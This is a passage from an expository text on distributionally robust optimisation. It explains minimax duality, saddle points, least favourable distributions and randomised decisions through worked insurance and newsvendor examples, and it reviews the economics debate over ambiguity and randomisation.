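If there are finitely many outcomes and the ambiguity set contains every distribution over them, nature's side of the decision problem fits von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, because picking a distribution means picking a probability for each outcome. The decision-maker's side fits only if the decision-maker may also randomise. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to infinite sets of options. According to *On equivalent results in minimax theory* (2004), many of these later theorems, including one by Abraham Wald, follow from the 1928 theorem.

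Wald brought the idea into statistics. Freeman (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Abraham Wald*, credits him with being the first to formally treat estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of one general decision problem. Wald's 1939 paper proposed minimising the maximum risk and contained the notion of a least favourable distribution. Freeman adds that opinions differ on how much the proposal owed to von Neumann. Wald returned to minimising the maximum risk in a 1945 paper, and his 1950 book describes the connection with zero-sum games at length.

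In Wald's version, as described in Lyapunov's encyclopedia entry *Statistical game*, nature chooses the random process that produces the data. The statistician chooses a decision rule, which assigns a decision to every possible sample, and incurs the expected loss. For example, the owner of the machine could insure it only after four or more breakdowns in ten observations. Averaged over all samples, this rule has a risk of 1.04 if q is 0.1 and 4.17 if q is 0.5.

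Wald's statistician thus commits to a decision rule before seeing any data, and nature's choice affects both the sample and the later outcome. In distributionally robust optimisation with a ball around the empirical distribution, the sample is already fixed when the game begins. The decision-maker builds the ambiguity set from it and chooses a single decision. The mathematics is the same, but a low maximum risk means something different in each game. In Wald's game it limits the average loss over repeated samples, whereas in the distributionally robust game it limits the expected loss only under the distributions the decision-maker put into the set.

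### Letting nature move first

Now reverse the order of moves. Nature commits to a distribution Q, the decision-maker sees it and picks the best decision for it, and the payment is the optimal risk R*(Q). Nature therefore looks for the distribution with the highest optimal risk. This is the dual problem, and its value is

sup_{Q in U} inf_d R(Q, d) = sup_{Q in U} R*(Q).

The dual value is never higher than W*(U). For any distribution Q in U and any decision d,

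inf_{d'} R(Q, d') ≤ R(Q, d) ≤ sup_{Q' in U} R(Q', d).

The left-hand side does not depend on d and the right-hand side does not depend on Q, so the inequality survives when one takes the supremum over Q on the left and the infimum over d on the right. That gives

sup_{Q in U} inf_d R(Q, d) ≤ inf_d sup_{Q in U} R(Q, d) = W*(U).

This result is called weak duality. It means that moving second in the game is never a disadvantage, and it needs no assumptions about the loss, the decisions or the ambiguity set.

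In the two-outcome example, the two values are equal. If nature moves first, the decision-maker pays the smaller of 10q and 4. Nature maximizes this payment at 4 by choosing any q from 0.4 to 0.5. Learning the distribution in advance would therefore not reduce what the decision-maker pays in the game.

Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, add a third, still lower value to the comparison, for a decision-maker who learns the outcome before choosing. An owner who knew the outcome would insure only a machine that was about to break down, and would pay 4q on average. Nature could raise that average to no more than 2.

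### How a gap arises

The dual value can also be strictly lower than the worst-case optimal risk. Suppose the insurer withdraws full cover and offers only a policy D, which costs 6 and pays 14 after a breakdown. With D, the owner loses 6 if the machine keeps running and 10 + 6 − 14 = 2 if it breaks down, so the risk of D is 6 − 4q.

If the owner moves first, A has a worst-case risk of 5, at q = 0.5, and D has a worst-case risk of 5.6, at q = 0.1. The owner chooses A, so the worst-case optimal risk is 5. If nature moves first, the owner's risk is the smaller of 10q and 6 − 4q. That risk is highest at q = 3/7, where the two are equal, so the dual value is 30/7, or about 4.29. Nature does best with a high q against A and a low q against D, so it gains about 0.71 from seeing the owner's choice.

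The gap disappears if the owner can buy any fraction of the policy. Five sevenths of D costs 4.29 and pays out 10 after a breakdown, which exactly covers the damage. The owner then loses 4.29 whatever happens, and nature gains nothing from moving second. The set of decisions is now convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If the options are indivisible, there may be no compromise that does tolerably well against all of nature's responses.

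The loss must be convex in the decision, in addition to the set of decisions being convex, so that the loss of an average of two decisions is never higher than the average of their losses. Bomze and colleagues construct a case that violates this condition. They use standard quadratic optimisation, whose applications include portfolio selection and clustering. The decision-maker divides one unit among n options, and the loss is a quadratic function of the shares, with coefficients given by a matrix. The nominal matrix has −1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the loss is minus the sum of the squared shares. Putting everything into one option gives a loss of −1, while an even split gives a higher loss of −1/n. Nature may change the matrix by a Euclidean distance of at most θ, where θ is less than 1.

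If the decision-maker moves first and puts everything into one option, nature uses its whole budget on that option's coefficient, and the loss becomes θ − 1. If nature moves first, it must act before the decision-maker picks an option. It then does best to raise all n diagonal coefficients equally, by θ/√n each, and the loss is θ/√n − 1. With 100 options and θ = 0.5, the loss is −0.5 when the decision-maker moves first and −0.95 when nature does. A decision-maker who solved the dual problem because it looked easier, and relied on its value, would be far too optimistic.

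Bomze and colleagues state this example for a single uncertain matrix, but it also applies to distributions. The loss is linear in the matrix, so the expected loss depends only on the matrix's mean. They prove that the means of the distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius θ fill a ball of radius θ around the nominal mean.

The gap also depends on how one measures distance. If nature may change every coefficient by up to a fixed amount, independently of the others, it raises them all by that amount. This choice is the worst one for every division of the unit, so nature does not need to see the decision. The two values are therefore equal even though the loss is still not convex, as was also the case in the original example with only A and B.

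The ambiguity set needs to be convex too. Suppose that the owner can buy any share of D up to the whole policy, but nature can choose only q = 0.1 or q = 0.5. The worst-case optimal risk is still 4.29. If nature moves first, the owner's lowest risk is 1 at q = 0.1, from buying nothing, and 4 at q = 0.5, from buying the whole policy. The dual value is only 4, because nature can no longer choose q = 3/7. Adding the intermediate values to the ambiguity set would close the gap without raising any decision's worst-case risk. An expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the risk at an intermediate q is a weighted average of the risks at the two ends.

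### Why convexity is not enough

The two values can differ even in a convex problem if both players' choices are unbounded. Suppose a firm can choose any capacity x at no cost, and its loss is the share of demand it cannot serve. When demand is z, this share is 1 − x/z if z exceeds x and zero otherwise, which is convex in x. Demand is at least 1 and has no upper limit, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution of demand.

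Whatever capacity the firm chooses, nature can make demand so large that almost all of it goes unserved, so every capacity has a worst-case risk of 1. But if nature chooses the distribution first, the firm can choose a capacity that covers nearly all demand nearly all of the time. The optimal risk is therefore 0 under every distribution, which makes the dual value 0.

Limiting either player removes the gap. If demand cannot exceed some maximum, the firm builds that much capacity and both values are 0. If capacity cannot exceed some maximum, nature can make demand enormous without seeing the firm's choice, and both values are 1. Compactness is the formal version of such a limit. An interval of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points. For a set of distributions, compactness implies that no sequence in the set can send a fixed amount of probability off to infinity.

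Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 combines these conditions. The set of decisions and the ambiguity set must both be convex, and at least one of them must be compact. The risk must be convex in the decision and concave in the distribution, and it meets the second requirement if it is linear in the distribution. (Sion needed slightly less than convexity and concavity.) The risk must also be lower semicontinuous in the decision, so that it does not jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of decisions, and upper semicontinuous in the distribution, so that it does not jump downwards at the limit of a sequence of distributions. Without these properties, a player could get close to a good value along a sequence but do worse at its limit.

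Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, noted that his earlier theory required a compact set of distributions, and that some of the most common problems in statistics violate this requirement. For example, the normal distributions with variance 1 and an unknown mean do not form a compact set, because the mean can be arbitrarily large. Statisticians can usually restrict the mean to a bounded range in practice, but Wald still removed the compactness requirement for discrete data and replaced it with a weaker condition for continuous data. He proved that rules minimising the maximum risk still exist under rather weak conditions.

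### Saddle points

Equal values tell the decision-maker that the order of moves does not matter. They do not ensure that either player has a best move. A saddle point is a decision d* and a distribution Q* in U such that

R(Q, d*) ≤ R(Q*, d*) ≤ R(Q*, d)

for every distribution Q in U and every decision d. The left inequality means that nature cannot collect more from d* by switching to another distribution. The right inequality means that the decision-maker cannot pay less under Q* by switching to another decision. In game theory, such a pair is a Nash equilibrium.

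A saddle point exists exactly when the two values are equal, some decision attains the worst-case optimal risk, and some distribution attains the dual value. To see why these conditions suffice, take such a d* and Q*. Then

R*(Q*) ≤ R(Q*, d*) ≤ W(U, d*).

The left end is the dual value and the right end is the worst-case optimal risk. If they are equal, all three terms are equal, and both inequalities in the definition follow. The argument works for any such decision and distribution, so every such pair is a saddle point.

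For the firm with limited capacity, both values of the game are 1, but there is no saddle point because nature can approach 1 but not reach it. Under any distribution of demand, the firm serves a positive share on average, so the optimal risk is below 1. A saddle point can also fail to exist when the decision-maker has ever better decisions but no best one.

Shafiee and colleagues derived conditions for a saddle point when the ambiguity set is an optimal transport ball. This ball generalises the Wasserstein ball by letting the analyst choose the transport cost of moving probability from one outcome to another, which need not be convex or even symmetric. Their theorem assumes a convex set of decisions and a loss that is convex in the decision, and gives separate conditions for each player.

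The conditions on the decision-maker's side rule out best decisions that lie at infinity. The main condition is that, under at least one distribution in the ball, the decisions with a risk below any given level form a compact set. This holds, for example, if extreme decisions have a high enough risk under the nominal distribution. Together with a mild form of continuity and at least one decision with a finite worst-case risk, this condition makes the two values equal and ensures that a robust decision exists.

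Nature's conditions are that the cost of moving probability grows at least as fast as some power p of the distance, which makes the ball compact, and that the loss grows more slowly than that power. Otherwise, nature might prefer to move ever smaller amounts of probability ever further away, without reaching a best distribution. If these conditions hold and the dual value is not minus infinity, the two values are again equal and nature has a best distribution. When both sets of conditions hold, there is a saddle point.

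The growth condition is stricter than necessary in some problems. One example is the earlier newsvendor problem with a normal model of demand, a shortage cost of 4, an overstocking cost of 1 and a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 2. The cost grows in proportion to demand, which is just too fast for the theorem to apply. But nature can raise the highest fifth of possible demands by 10 units each. This moves the probability by an average distance of 0.2 × 10 = 2, exactly the radius, and raises the expected cost of the nominal order from 28 to 36, its worst-case risk. The 80th percentile of demand remains at 116.8, so the nominal order is still optimal under the changed distribution. The order and the changed distribution therefore form a saddle point, which also explains why the adversary left the order unchanged in this problem.

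### Worst-case and least favourable distributions

A worst-case distribution maximises the risk of a given decision, so different decisions may have different worst-case distributions. A least favourable distribution maximises the lowest risk achievable across all available decisions, and this maximum is the dual value.

In the two-outcome example, the worst-case distribution for A is q = 0.5. For B, every q from 0.1 to 0.5 is a worst case, because B always costs 4, but only the values from 0.4 to 0.5 are least favourable. At q = 0.2, an owner who has committed to B still pays 4, but an owner who knew q would leave the machine uninsured and pay 2. B therefore forms a saddle point with q = 0.45 but not with q = 0.2.

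Adding a decision can change which distributions are least favourable without changing the robust decision's own worst cases. Suppose the owner can also buy the partial policy C, with a risk of 3 + 2q. At q = 0.45, C has a risk of 3.9, so nature can no longer force a risk of 4 there. Only q = 0.5 remains least favourable, although every q from 0.1 to 0.5 is still a worst case for B.

When the two values are equal, every least favourable distribution is also a worst-case distribution for every robust decision. However, a distribution can be worst-case for every robust decision without being least favourable, as q = 0.2 shows. When the two values differ, a least favourable distribution can fail to be a worst-case distribution for a robust decision. For example, if only A and the indivisible policy D are available, the least favourable value of q is 3/7, but the robust decision is A, and its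 worst case is q = 0.5.

Least favourable distributions are usually harder to find than worst-case distributions for a fixed decision. When the decision is fixed, nature maximises a linear function of the distribution. In the dual problem, it maximises the lowest of many linear functions, one for each decision, such as the smaller of 10q and 4. If the nominal distribution has finitely many possible outcomes and certain convexity conditions hold, Shafiee and colleagues can still reduce both the original problem and its dual to finite convex programs, which standard software can solve. In some problems, the least favourable distribution has a simple form. In estimating a signal with the smallest mean squared error, for instance, a Gaussian nominal distribution and a type-2 Wasserstein ball, which limits the average squared distance that probability moves, give a Gaussian least favourable distribution.

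Lyapunov points out that in some statistical games, the dual problem is still easier to solve. One can guess a least favourable distribution, compute the best decision under it, and check whether any distribution in the ambiguity set gives that decision a higher risk. If none does, the guess was right and the decision is robust. This also proves that the primal and dual values are equal, so one does not have to know in advance that the conditions of a minimax theorem hold.

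### Checking Scarf's saddle point

Scarf's problem shows how such a check works. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, an unsold unit costs 1, and a unit of unmet demand costs 4. The proposed saddle point pairs an order of 115 with a distribution in which demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. This distribution is in the ambiguity set because its mean is 72 + 28 = 100 and its variance is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,600 = 400.

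The newsvendor cannot gain by changing the order. For any order x from 90 to 140, the expected cost under the two-point distribution is

0.8(x − 90) + 0.2 × 4(140 − x) = 40.

Below 90, each unit taken off the order adds 4 to the cost. Above 140, each extra unit adds 1. Orders from 90 to 140, including 115, are therefore equally good.

Nature cannot gain by changing the distribution either. The bound behind Scarf's rule implies that no distribution with this mean and standard deviation can raise the average cost of an order of 115 above 40. A distribution reaches that bound only if demand is always the same distance from the order. The two-point distribution, with both levels 25 units from 115, is the only one in the ambiguity set that meets this condition. It is therefore the only worst-case distribution for this order, and hence the only least favourable distribution.

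A robust decision is optimal under the least favourable distribution, but decisions that are not robust can be optimal under it too. Under that distribution, orders of 90 and 140 have the same risk as the robust order of 115. But if nature can respond to the order, the worst-case risk is about 71 for an order of 90 and about 52 for an order of 140, both higher than for 115.

### Nature's equilibrium images

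Shafiee and colleagues computed saddle points for a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. The classifier multiplies the features of an example, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, by weights, adds the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Its hinge loss is zero when the sum has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1, and otherwise increases linearly as the sum moves in the wrong direction. Nature may change the features of the training examples but not their labels.

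The zero-sum game between the decision-maker and nature can provably have a continuum of saddle points. One experiment used 20 two-feature training examples, ten from each class, and an optimal transport ball of radius 0.1. Nature could use its whole budget on one suitable example or spread it over several, and all the resulting distributions were least favourable.

An even smaller case illustrates both the continuum and the difference between worst-case and least favourable examples. Suppose there are two training examples, each with probability 1/2, and a single feature, which is 1 for the positive example and −1 for the negative one. With a radius of 0.1, the robust weight is 1 and the worst-case optimal risk is 0.1.

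Nature can raise the risk to 0.1 by moving both features 0.1 towards zero, which gives each example a hinge loss of 0.1 under a weight of 1. This is a worst-case distribution for that weight, but a classifier with a weight of 1.12 would have zero loss on it.

To raise the risk of every classifier, nature has to move a small amount of probability a long way. It can move a probability of 0.1 from the positive example at 1 to 0. The weighted sum at 0 is zero whatever the weight, so the hinge loss there is 1 and no classifier can have a risk below 0.1. Nature can also move a probability of only 0.05 twice as far, to −1. These positive examples are then identical to the negative ones, and no classifier can classify both correctly. Any choice between these two also works, and each gives a least favourable distribution.

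In the second experiment, Shafiee and colleagues looked for this difference in images. They computed the robust classifier for the first ten images in a collection of handwritten 3s and 8s. For several radii, they then compared a worst-case distribution, which is nature's best response to that classifier, with a least favourable distribution, which is nature's equilibrium strategy. The images from the worst-case distribution differed from the originals in a few pixels that looked like noise. Some images from the least favourable distribution were much more misleading. The sixth training image, which looks like an 8, turned into what looks like a 3 at every positive radius, while keeping its label. Shafiee and colleagues conclude that nature's best response can at best deceive an algorithm, whereas its equilibrium distribution can deceive a human. They suggest this is because the equilibrium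 distribution has to fool every classifier, not just one.

The one-feature example supports that explanation, because its least favourable examples can also end up looking like the other class. Ten images illustrate the effect but cannot show how often it occurs, or whether it occurs with other digits, larger samples or other kinds of image. Shafiee and colleagues judged by eye which images would deceive a human and report no test with human viewers. The comparison also depends on the software, because a robust classifier can have many worst-case distributions, including all the least favourable ones, and the solver returned an arbitrary one.

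Shafiee and colleagues see a practical use for such images as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. Adversarial examples often fool models other than the one they were designed for, and training on examples that do so may make a model more robust. They argue that a least favourable distribution provides these examples systematically because it does not depend on any single model. However, this applies only to models in the set of available decisions, which in the experiment were linear classifiers, so the result does not establish that the same images would fool a neural network.

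### What a saddle point gives the decision-maker

If there is a saddle point, the robust decision also minimizes expected loss under one distribution in the ambiguity set, the least favourable distribution. The decision-maker can therefore justify the decision as an optimal choice for someone who believed in that distribution. However, the least favourable distribution need not be a good estimate of the true one.

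The decision-maker can also check whether the least favourable distribution is plausible. Scarf's order of 198.5 at a shortage cost of 99 is optimal if demand is 98 with probability 0.99 and 299 with probability 0.01. If the newsvendor knows that demand has never come close to 299, and has good reason to think it cannot, then the ambiguity set leaves out relevant information. Adding an upper limit on demand to the set would then be better than accepting the order or rejecting the method.

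Without a saddle point, the robust decision may not be optimal for any distribution. Suppose that the owner can leave the machine uninsured, buy the indivisible policy D, or buy full cover at a raised premium of 4.5. The worst-case risks are 5, 5.6 and 4.5, so full cover is the robust decision. But if a breakdown has probability q, the risk is 10q without insurance and 6 − 4q with D, and the smaller of the two never exceeds 4.29. Full cover therefore does not minimise expected loss for any value of q.

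## Randomised decisions and what nature can see

When options are indivisible, the owner of the machine cannot choose a compromise between them, and nature can gain from seeing which one the owner picks. But the owner can always pick at random, which can lower the worst-case risk, though never the risk under a single known distribution.

Suppose the owner can only leave the machine uninsured, which is decision A, or buy an indivisible policy that costs 6 and pays 16 after a breakdown. From here on, C refers to this policy instead of the earlier partial policy. With C, the owner loses 6 if the machine keeps running and nothing if it breaks down, so C's risk is 6 − 6q. As before, q lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

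A has a worst-case risk of 5, at q = 0.5, and C has one of 5.4, at q = 0.1. The lowest worst-case risk from a pure decision (one made without randomising) is therefore 5. If nature moves first, the owner's risk is the smaller of 10q (from A) and 6 − 6q (from C), which is highest at q = 0.375, where both equal 3.75.

Now let the owner choose A with probability p and C otherwise. The risk of this mixture is

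10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q) = 6(1 − p) + (16p − 6)q.

At p = 0.375, the term with q vanishes and the risk is 3.75 whatever q is. The gap between 5 and 3.75 has closed. (To get this probability, the owner can toss three fair coins and choose A if exactly one shows heads.)

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.375 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of A | 1 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Risk of C | 5.4 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Risk of the mixture | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

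The probabilities need not be exactly right to lower the worst-case risk. A fair coin lowers it from 5 to 4, and any p between 1/11 and 1 lowers it by some amount.

### Why the mixture helps only against several distributions

Under one known distribution, the risk of a randomised decision is the weighted average of the risks of the decisions it mixes. That average is never lower than the smallest of those risks, so the decision-maker can do at least as well by choosing the lowest-risk decision without randomising.

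With an ambiguity set, nature has to use the same distribution against both components of the mixture. The distribution that is worst for A is good for C, and the other way round. In symbols,

sup_{Q in U} [p R(Q, A) + (1 − p) R(Q, C)] ≤ p W(U, A) + (1 − p) W(U, C).

At p = 0.375, the left side is 3.75 and the right side is 5.25.

The mixture helps because the ambiguity set contains distributions that favour different decisions. If the owner knew that q was at most 0.3, A would be better than C at every possible q, and randomising between them could only do harm. Mixing A with the original full cover B does not help either, because B always costs 4 and A costs at least 4 at q = 0.5. In general, if there are finitely many decisions and the ambiguity set is convex, a minimax theorem applied to the mixing probabilities shows that the best mixture attains the dual value. The most that randomising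 can save is therefore the gap between the worst-case optimal risk and the dual value.

Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, give an algorithm for finding the probabilities when there are many decisions. It relies on the worst-case risk being a convex function of the probabilities. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities, finds the worst distribution for the current mixture, shifts probability away from the decisions that do badly under that distribution, and repeats. The answer is the average of the mixtures from all the rounds. If no risk exceeds M, then 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds are enough to come within ε of the best mixture of I decisions, so going from a thousand decisions to a million only doubles the number of rounds. Each round takes longer, however, because the algorithm updates the probability of every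 decision. They applied the method to choosing where to run a policy experiment, and found that drawing the site with equal probabilities was usually not close to optimal.

### What nature must not see

The value of 3.75 depends on nature fixing q before the coin lands. Nature may know that the owner will choose A with probability 0.375, but not which decision the coin has picked. If nature sees the result first, it sets q = 0.5 against A and q = 0.1 against C, and the same mixture costs

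0.375 × 5 + 0.625 × 5.4 = 5.25.

That is worse than A alone. With this timing, the risk of any mixture is an average of the worst-case risks of its pure decisions, so it cannot be lower than the worst-case risk of the best pure decision.

A decision-maker facing a real opponent can try to find out what that opponent sees. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, point to security games, in which the side that moves first can gain from randomising if the other side observes only the probabilities. In distributionally robust optimisation, nature is imaginary, so whether it moves before or after the random draw is an assumption about how to judge a random choice.

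### The dispute over the timing

Economists have argued about this assumption since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described people who would rather bet on a known fifty-fifty chance than on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Saito, 2011) recounts Howard Raiffa's reply from the same year, that such a person can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is then one half whatever the colour of the ball, so the unknown mix no longer matters. Raiffa's calculation corresponds to nature moving before the coin lands.

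Saito objects that once the coin has landed, the person holds a bet on one colour, and the chance of winning is still unknown. A toss made after the ball is drawn would be different, because the coin alone would decide the payoff, whatever the ball's colour. Anscombe and Aumann's standard framework contains an axiom that makes the two tosses equally good. Saito replaces this axiom with a weaker one and obtains a criterion with a weight δ. In terms of losses, the criterion is δ times the worst case of the average plus 1 − δ times the average of the worst cases, and Raiffa's position corresponds to δ = 1.

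For the machine, the value of the mixture is then 3.75δ + 5.25(1 − δ), which is below 5 if δ is greater than 1/6. In that case the best mixture is still to choose A with probability 0.375. If δ is less than 1/6, the owner should choose A outright. An owner who gives even modest weight to Raiffa's view should therefore randomise.

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, divide nature's move into two steps. Nature picks a set of distributions before the decision-maker moves and one distribution from that set afterwards. Suppose nature must first decide whether q lies between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.3 and 0.5, and can set the exact value after the coin lands. In the lower range, A can cost up to 3 and C up to 5.4. In the upper range, A can cost up to 5 and C up to 4.2. The mixture's worst-case cost is 4.5 in either range, halfway between 3.75 and 5.25, while the worst-case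 risks of A and C alone are still 5 and 5.4. Randomising therefore removes part of the ambiguity, and how much it removes depends on how much of its choice nature must make before the coin lands.

Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, show that a bet can be described in two ways. Suppose it pays $10 if a coin shows heads and a ball is red, or if the coin shows tails and the ball is black. The coin can be seen as choosing between two ambiguous bets on colour, which seems to reduce the ambiguity. The ball can also be seen as choosing between a bet on heads and a bet on tails, which introduces ambiguity into bets that had none. They develop a theory in which the coin resolves first and the combined bet is as ambiguous as a bet on red, but they consider both timings equally plausible in general and leave the choice to the application.

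Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and argue that people have reason to dislike deciding by coin toss. Suppose someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing can bet on a warm day in either city. If a coin toss decides between the bets, the person still ends up with an ambiguous bet, and has had to think about both cities instead of one. In their model, a person can narrow the set of distributions through mental effort, and this is easier for one bet than for a coin toss between two. If the person instead picks the set that makes the coin toss look worst, the model predicts that they will like coin tosses, and it includes Ke and Zhang's model as a special case.

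Experimental subjects also disagree about whether randomising before the draw helps. Saito discusses an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which 35 subjects preferred a randomisation that came after the draw. Of these, only 6 also liked tossing a coin before the draw, 17 were indifferent and 12 disliked it. Researchers often pay subjects for one of their choices, picked at random, and this lottery can serve as Raiffa's coin. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon and colleagues, 2022) found that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices and the lottery as a single problem, while the other half looked at each choice separately. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports that explaining the decision problem more fully moved subjects towards ambiguity-averse choices. This suggests that the aversion is not just a failure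 to understand the problem, but it does not establish which timing a careful decision-maker should assume.

For the machine, there is a good case for letting nature move first, because the owner's coin toss does not change the probability of a breakdown. Before the toss, the mixture has an expected loss of 3.75 for every q, whether or not we assume an adversary. But after the toss, the owner must act on either A or C.

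### After the coin has landed

Suppose the coin picks C. The owner has learned nothing about q, so the ambiguity set still runs from 0.1 to 0.5. C's worst-case risk is 5.4 and A's is 5, so an owner who applies the worst-case rule again will switch to A. But an owner who always switches always ends up with A, and so loses the guarantee of 3.75.

If the toss comes up A, the owner has a reason not to act on it. A has a worst-case risk of 5, and tossing again would return that risk to 3.75. As long as another toss is possible, tossing again looks better than acting on the last result.

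Delage and colleagues call this problem time inconsistency and suggest ways for the decision-maker to commit to the result: having a third party carry out the plan, signing a contract that penalises departing from it, or announcing it in advance so that their reputation is at stake. They accept that some people will see the inconsistency as a reason to reject any criterion that rewards randomising. They reply that such criteria are in routine use, and that anyone who uses one while ignoring random decisions may be giving up performance.

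Commitment devices make the owner follow the coin but do not give a reason to follow it. One possible reason is that the plan was good when the owner made it and no relevant fact has changed since. A reason against is that the hedge worked because A and C would do badly under different values of q, and once C is certain, the possibility of A no longer offsets C's risk. A decision-maker who minimises expected loss under one distribution never has this conflict. At q = 0.375, the least favourable value, A and C both have a risk of 3.75, so someone who believed that value was correct would have no reason to toss the coin or to ignore its result.

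If the owner applies the worst-case rule consistently, the worst-case optimal risk is therefore 3.75 when the owner can commit to the plan, or judges whole plans and sticks to them. If the owner will reconsider after the toss, the risk is 5, and the budget should not use 3.75.

### Which criteria gain and by how much

Randomising can also improve a decision under criteria other than worst-case expected loss. Delage and colleagues call a criterion ambiguity-averse if narrowing the set of distributions that a payoff might have never increases its measured risk, and if a payoff that is at least as good as another under every distribution in the ambiguity set is also at least as good overall. They also require that higher payoffs never increase the measured risk, and that adding a sure dollar lowers it by exactly one. Together, these conditions imply that the criterion equals the highest value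 of some risk measure over the ambiguity set. That measure can be expected loss or, for instance, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

They proved that every such criterion gains from randomising in at least one decision problem, provided that its value changes only slightly when the distribution of the payoff changes slightly. The proof also assumes that nothing is known about the distribution of some quantity. The proof uses an urn with balls of many colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, loses $1 if the drawn ball has that colour and otherwise wins $1. Any colour the player names might be the only one in the urn, so the worst case for every pure choice is a sure loss of $1. If there are ten colours and the player names one at random, the chance of losing is 1/10 whatever the urn contains, and the expected gain is $0.80.

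A player who looks only at the largest possible loss gains nothing from this, because losing $1 is still possible. That criterion violates the continuity condition because it treats a loss with a tiny probability the same as a certain loss.

The theorem guarantees a gain in a problem built for the purpose, so the gain in any practical problem has to be calculated. Delage and colleagues give an example with five projects, of which a manager can carry out one. Each project has a low and a high value, which are equally likely under the nominal distribution. Nature can make the low values more likely but has a limited budget to divide among the projects. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million. Randomising over the three most ambitious projects, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, raises this to $1.48 million. (Delage and colleagues name the most ambitious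 project as the best single choice, but by their own formula its worst case is a loss of $0.51 million, and the figure of $0.50 million belongs to the safest project.)

The mixture does so well because nature has to allocate its budget without knowing which project will go ahead, whereas against a single known project it could use the whole budget on that project. Under the nominal distribution, the mixture is worth about $2.31 million. Using the whole budget against any one of the three projects lowers that value by between $0.82 million and $0.83 million.

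Randomising can improve the score on some criteria even when the distribution is known, because these criteria do not simply average losses. One such criterion is the expected loss plus the average squared shortfall of payoffs below their mean. In the project example without ambiguity, the best single project scores −0.53 on this criterion (lower is better), while a mixture of two other projects scores −0.69.

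### When averaging makes the coin unnecessary

If decisions can be averaged and the loss is convex in the decision, randomising adds nothing. Let D be a random decision and E[D] its average. For every outcome z, Jensen's inequality gives

ℓ(E[D], z) ≤ E[ℓ(D, z)].

Whatever the outcome, the average decision therefore has a loss no greater than the random decision's average loss. Its risk is then no greater under any distribution, so its worst-case risk is no greater either. Delage and colleagues prove a more general version for convex risk measures.

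The newsvendor pays 1 for each unsold unit and 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Tossing a fair coin to choose between orders of 90 and 140 gives an average order of 115. If demand is 90, the coin toss and a fixed order of 115 both cost 25 on average, and if demand is 140, both cost 100. But if demand is 115, the coin toss costs 62.5 on average, while the fixed order costs nothing. The coin toss is not cheaper at any level of demand, so it doesn't help Scarf's newsvendor.

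The machine's owner would not need a coin if the insurer sold fractions of C. Five eighths of the policy costs 3.75 and pays 10 after a breakdown, so the owner loses 3.75 whether or not the machine breaks down. The mixture has the same expected loss, but the actual loss is 0, 6 or 10. The chance of losing 10 still depends on q, rising from about 4% at q = 0.1 to about 19% at q = 0.5. An owner who would be ruined by a loss of 10 should not treat the mixture and the partial policy as equivalent. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) also distinguishes randomising, which replaces ambiguity with chance, from diversifying, which secures wealth.

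An owner with eight machines that all have the same q can average without buying fractions, by leaving three uninsured and buying C for the other five. The total expected loss is then 30, or 3.75 per machine, for every q. This is a pure decision, so it does not matter what nature sees, and the owner tosses no coin whose result they might want to ignore.

The remaining cases are one-off choices between indivisible options, such as where to build a facility or which route to take. Delage and colleagues list scheduling, routing and hospital admissions among the problems where randomising might help, but they did not test whether it does. In some of these problems, randomising may be impossible or unacceptable. For such cases, *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) uses a belief about how well anyone could do to look for a pure decision that does as well as the best mixture.

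In terms of losses, the belief is that the optimal risk under the true distribution is not very low. Suppose the machine's owner thinks even someone who knew q would face an expected loss of at least 3. This rules out every q below 0.3, because A's expected loss would then be less than 3. On the remaining range, from 0.3 to 0.5, A's worst-case risk is still 5 but C's is only 4.2, so the owner should buy C. If the owner raises the figure from 3 to 3.75, only q = 0.375 remains, and both decisions have a risk of 3.75, the same as the mixture.

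Sturt proved that this holds in general. If the ambiguity set is convex and compact, and certain continuity conditions hold, the largest improvement such a belief can make to the guarantee equals the gap between the two orders of play. In one of Sturt's examples, a shop's best past selection of products earns $21 per customer, and no selection is guaranteed to earn more. A new selection is guaranteed to earn at least $20.50. The shop's owners might believe that the best possible selection earns no more than $30, because the manager who chose the past selections knew the customers well. If they are right, the guarantee for the new selection rises to about $22.10. Under the strongest such belief consistent with the sales data, it rises to about $23.88.

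Unlike the mixture, the pure decision depends on the belief being true. If q is really 0.1, the owner who bought C has a risk of 5.4, which is higher than the worst-case risk of A.

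## Arguments for and against judging a decision by its worst case

Under the worst-case rule, the machine's owner pays 4 for full cover, although the risk of going uninsured is only 3 under the best estimate of the breakdown probability. Anyone who recommends that choice has to explain why the highest risk in the ambiguity set should matter more than the risk under the best estimate. Defenders of the rule point out that many people avoid unknown odds, and they cite theorems showing that only this rule satisfies a few plausible conditions on choices.

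### Ellsberg's urns

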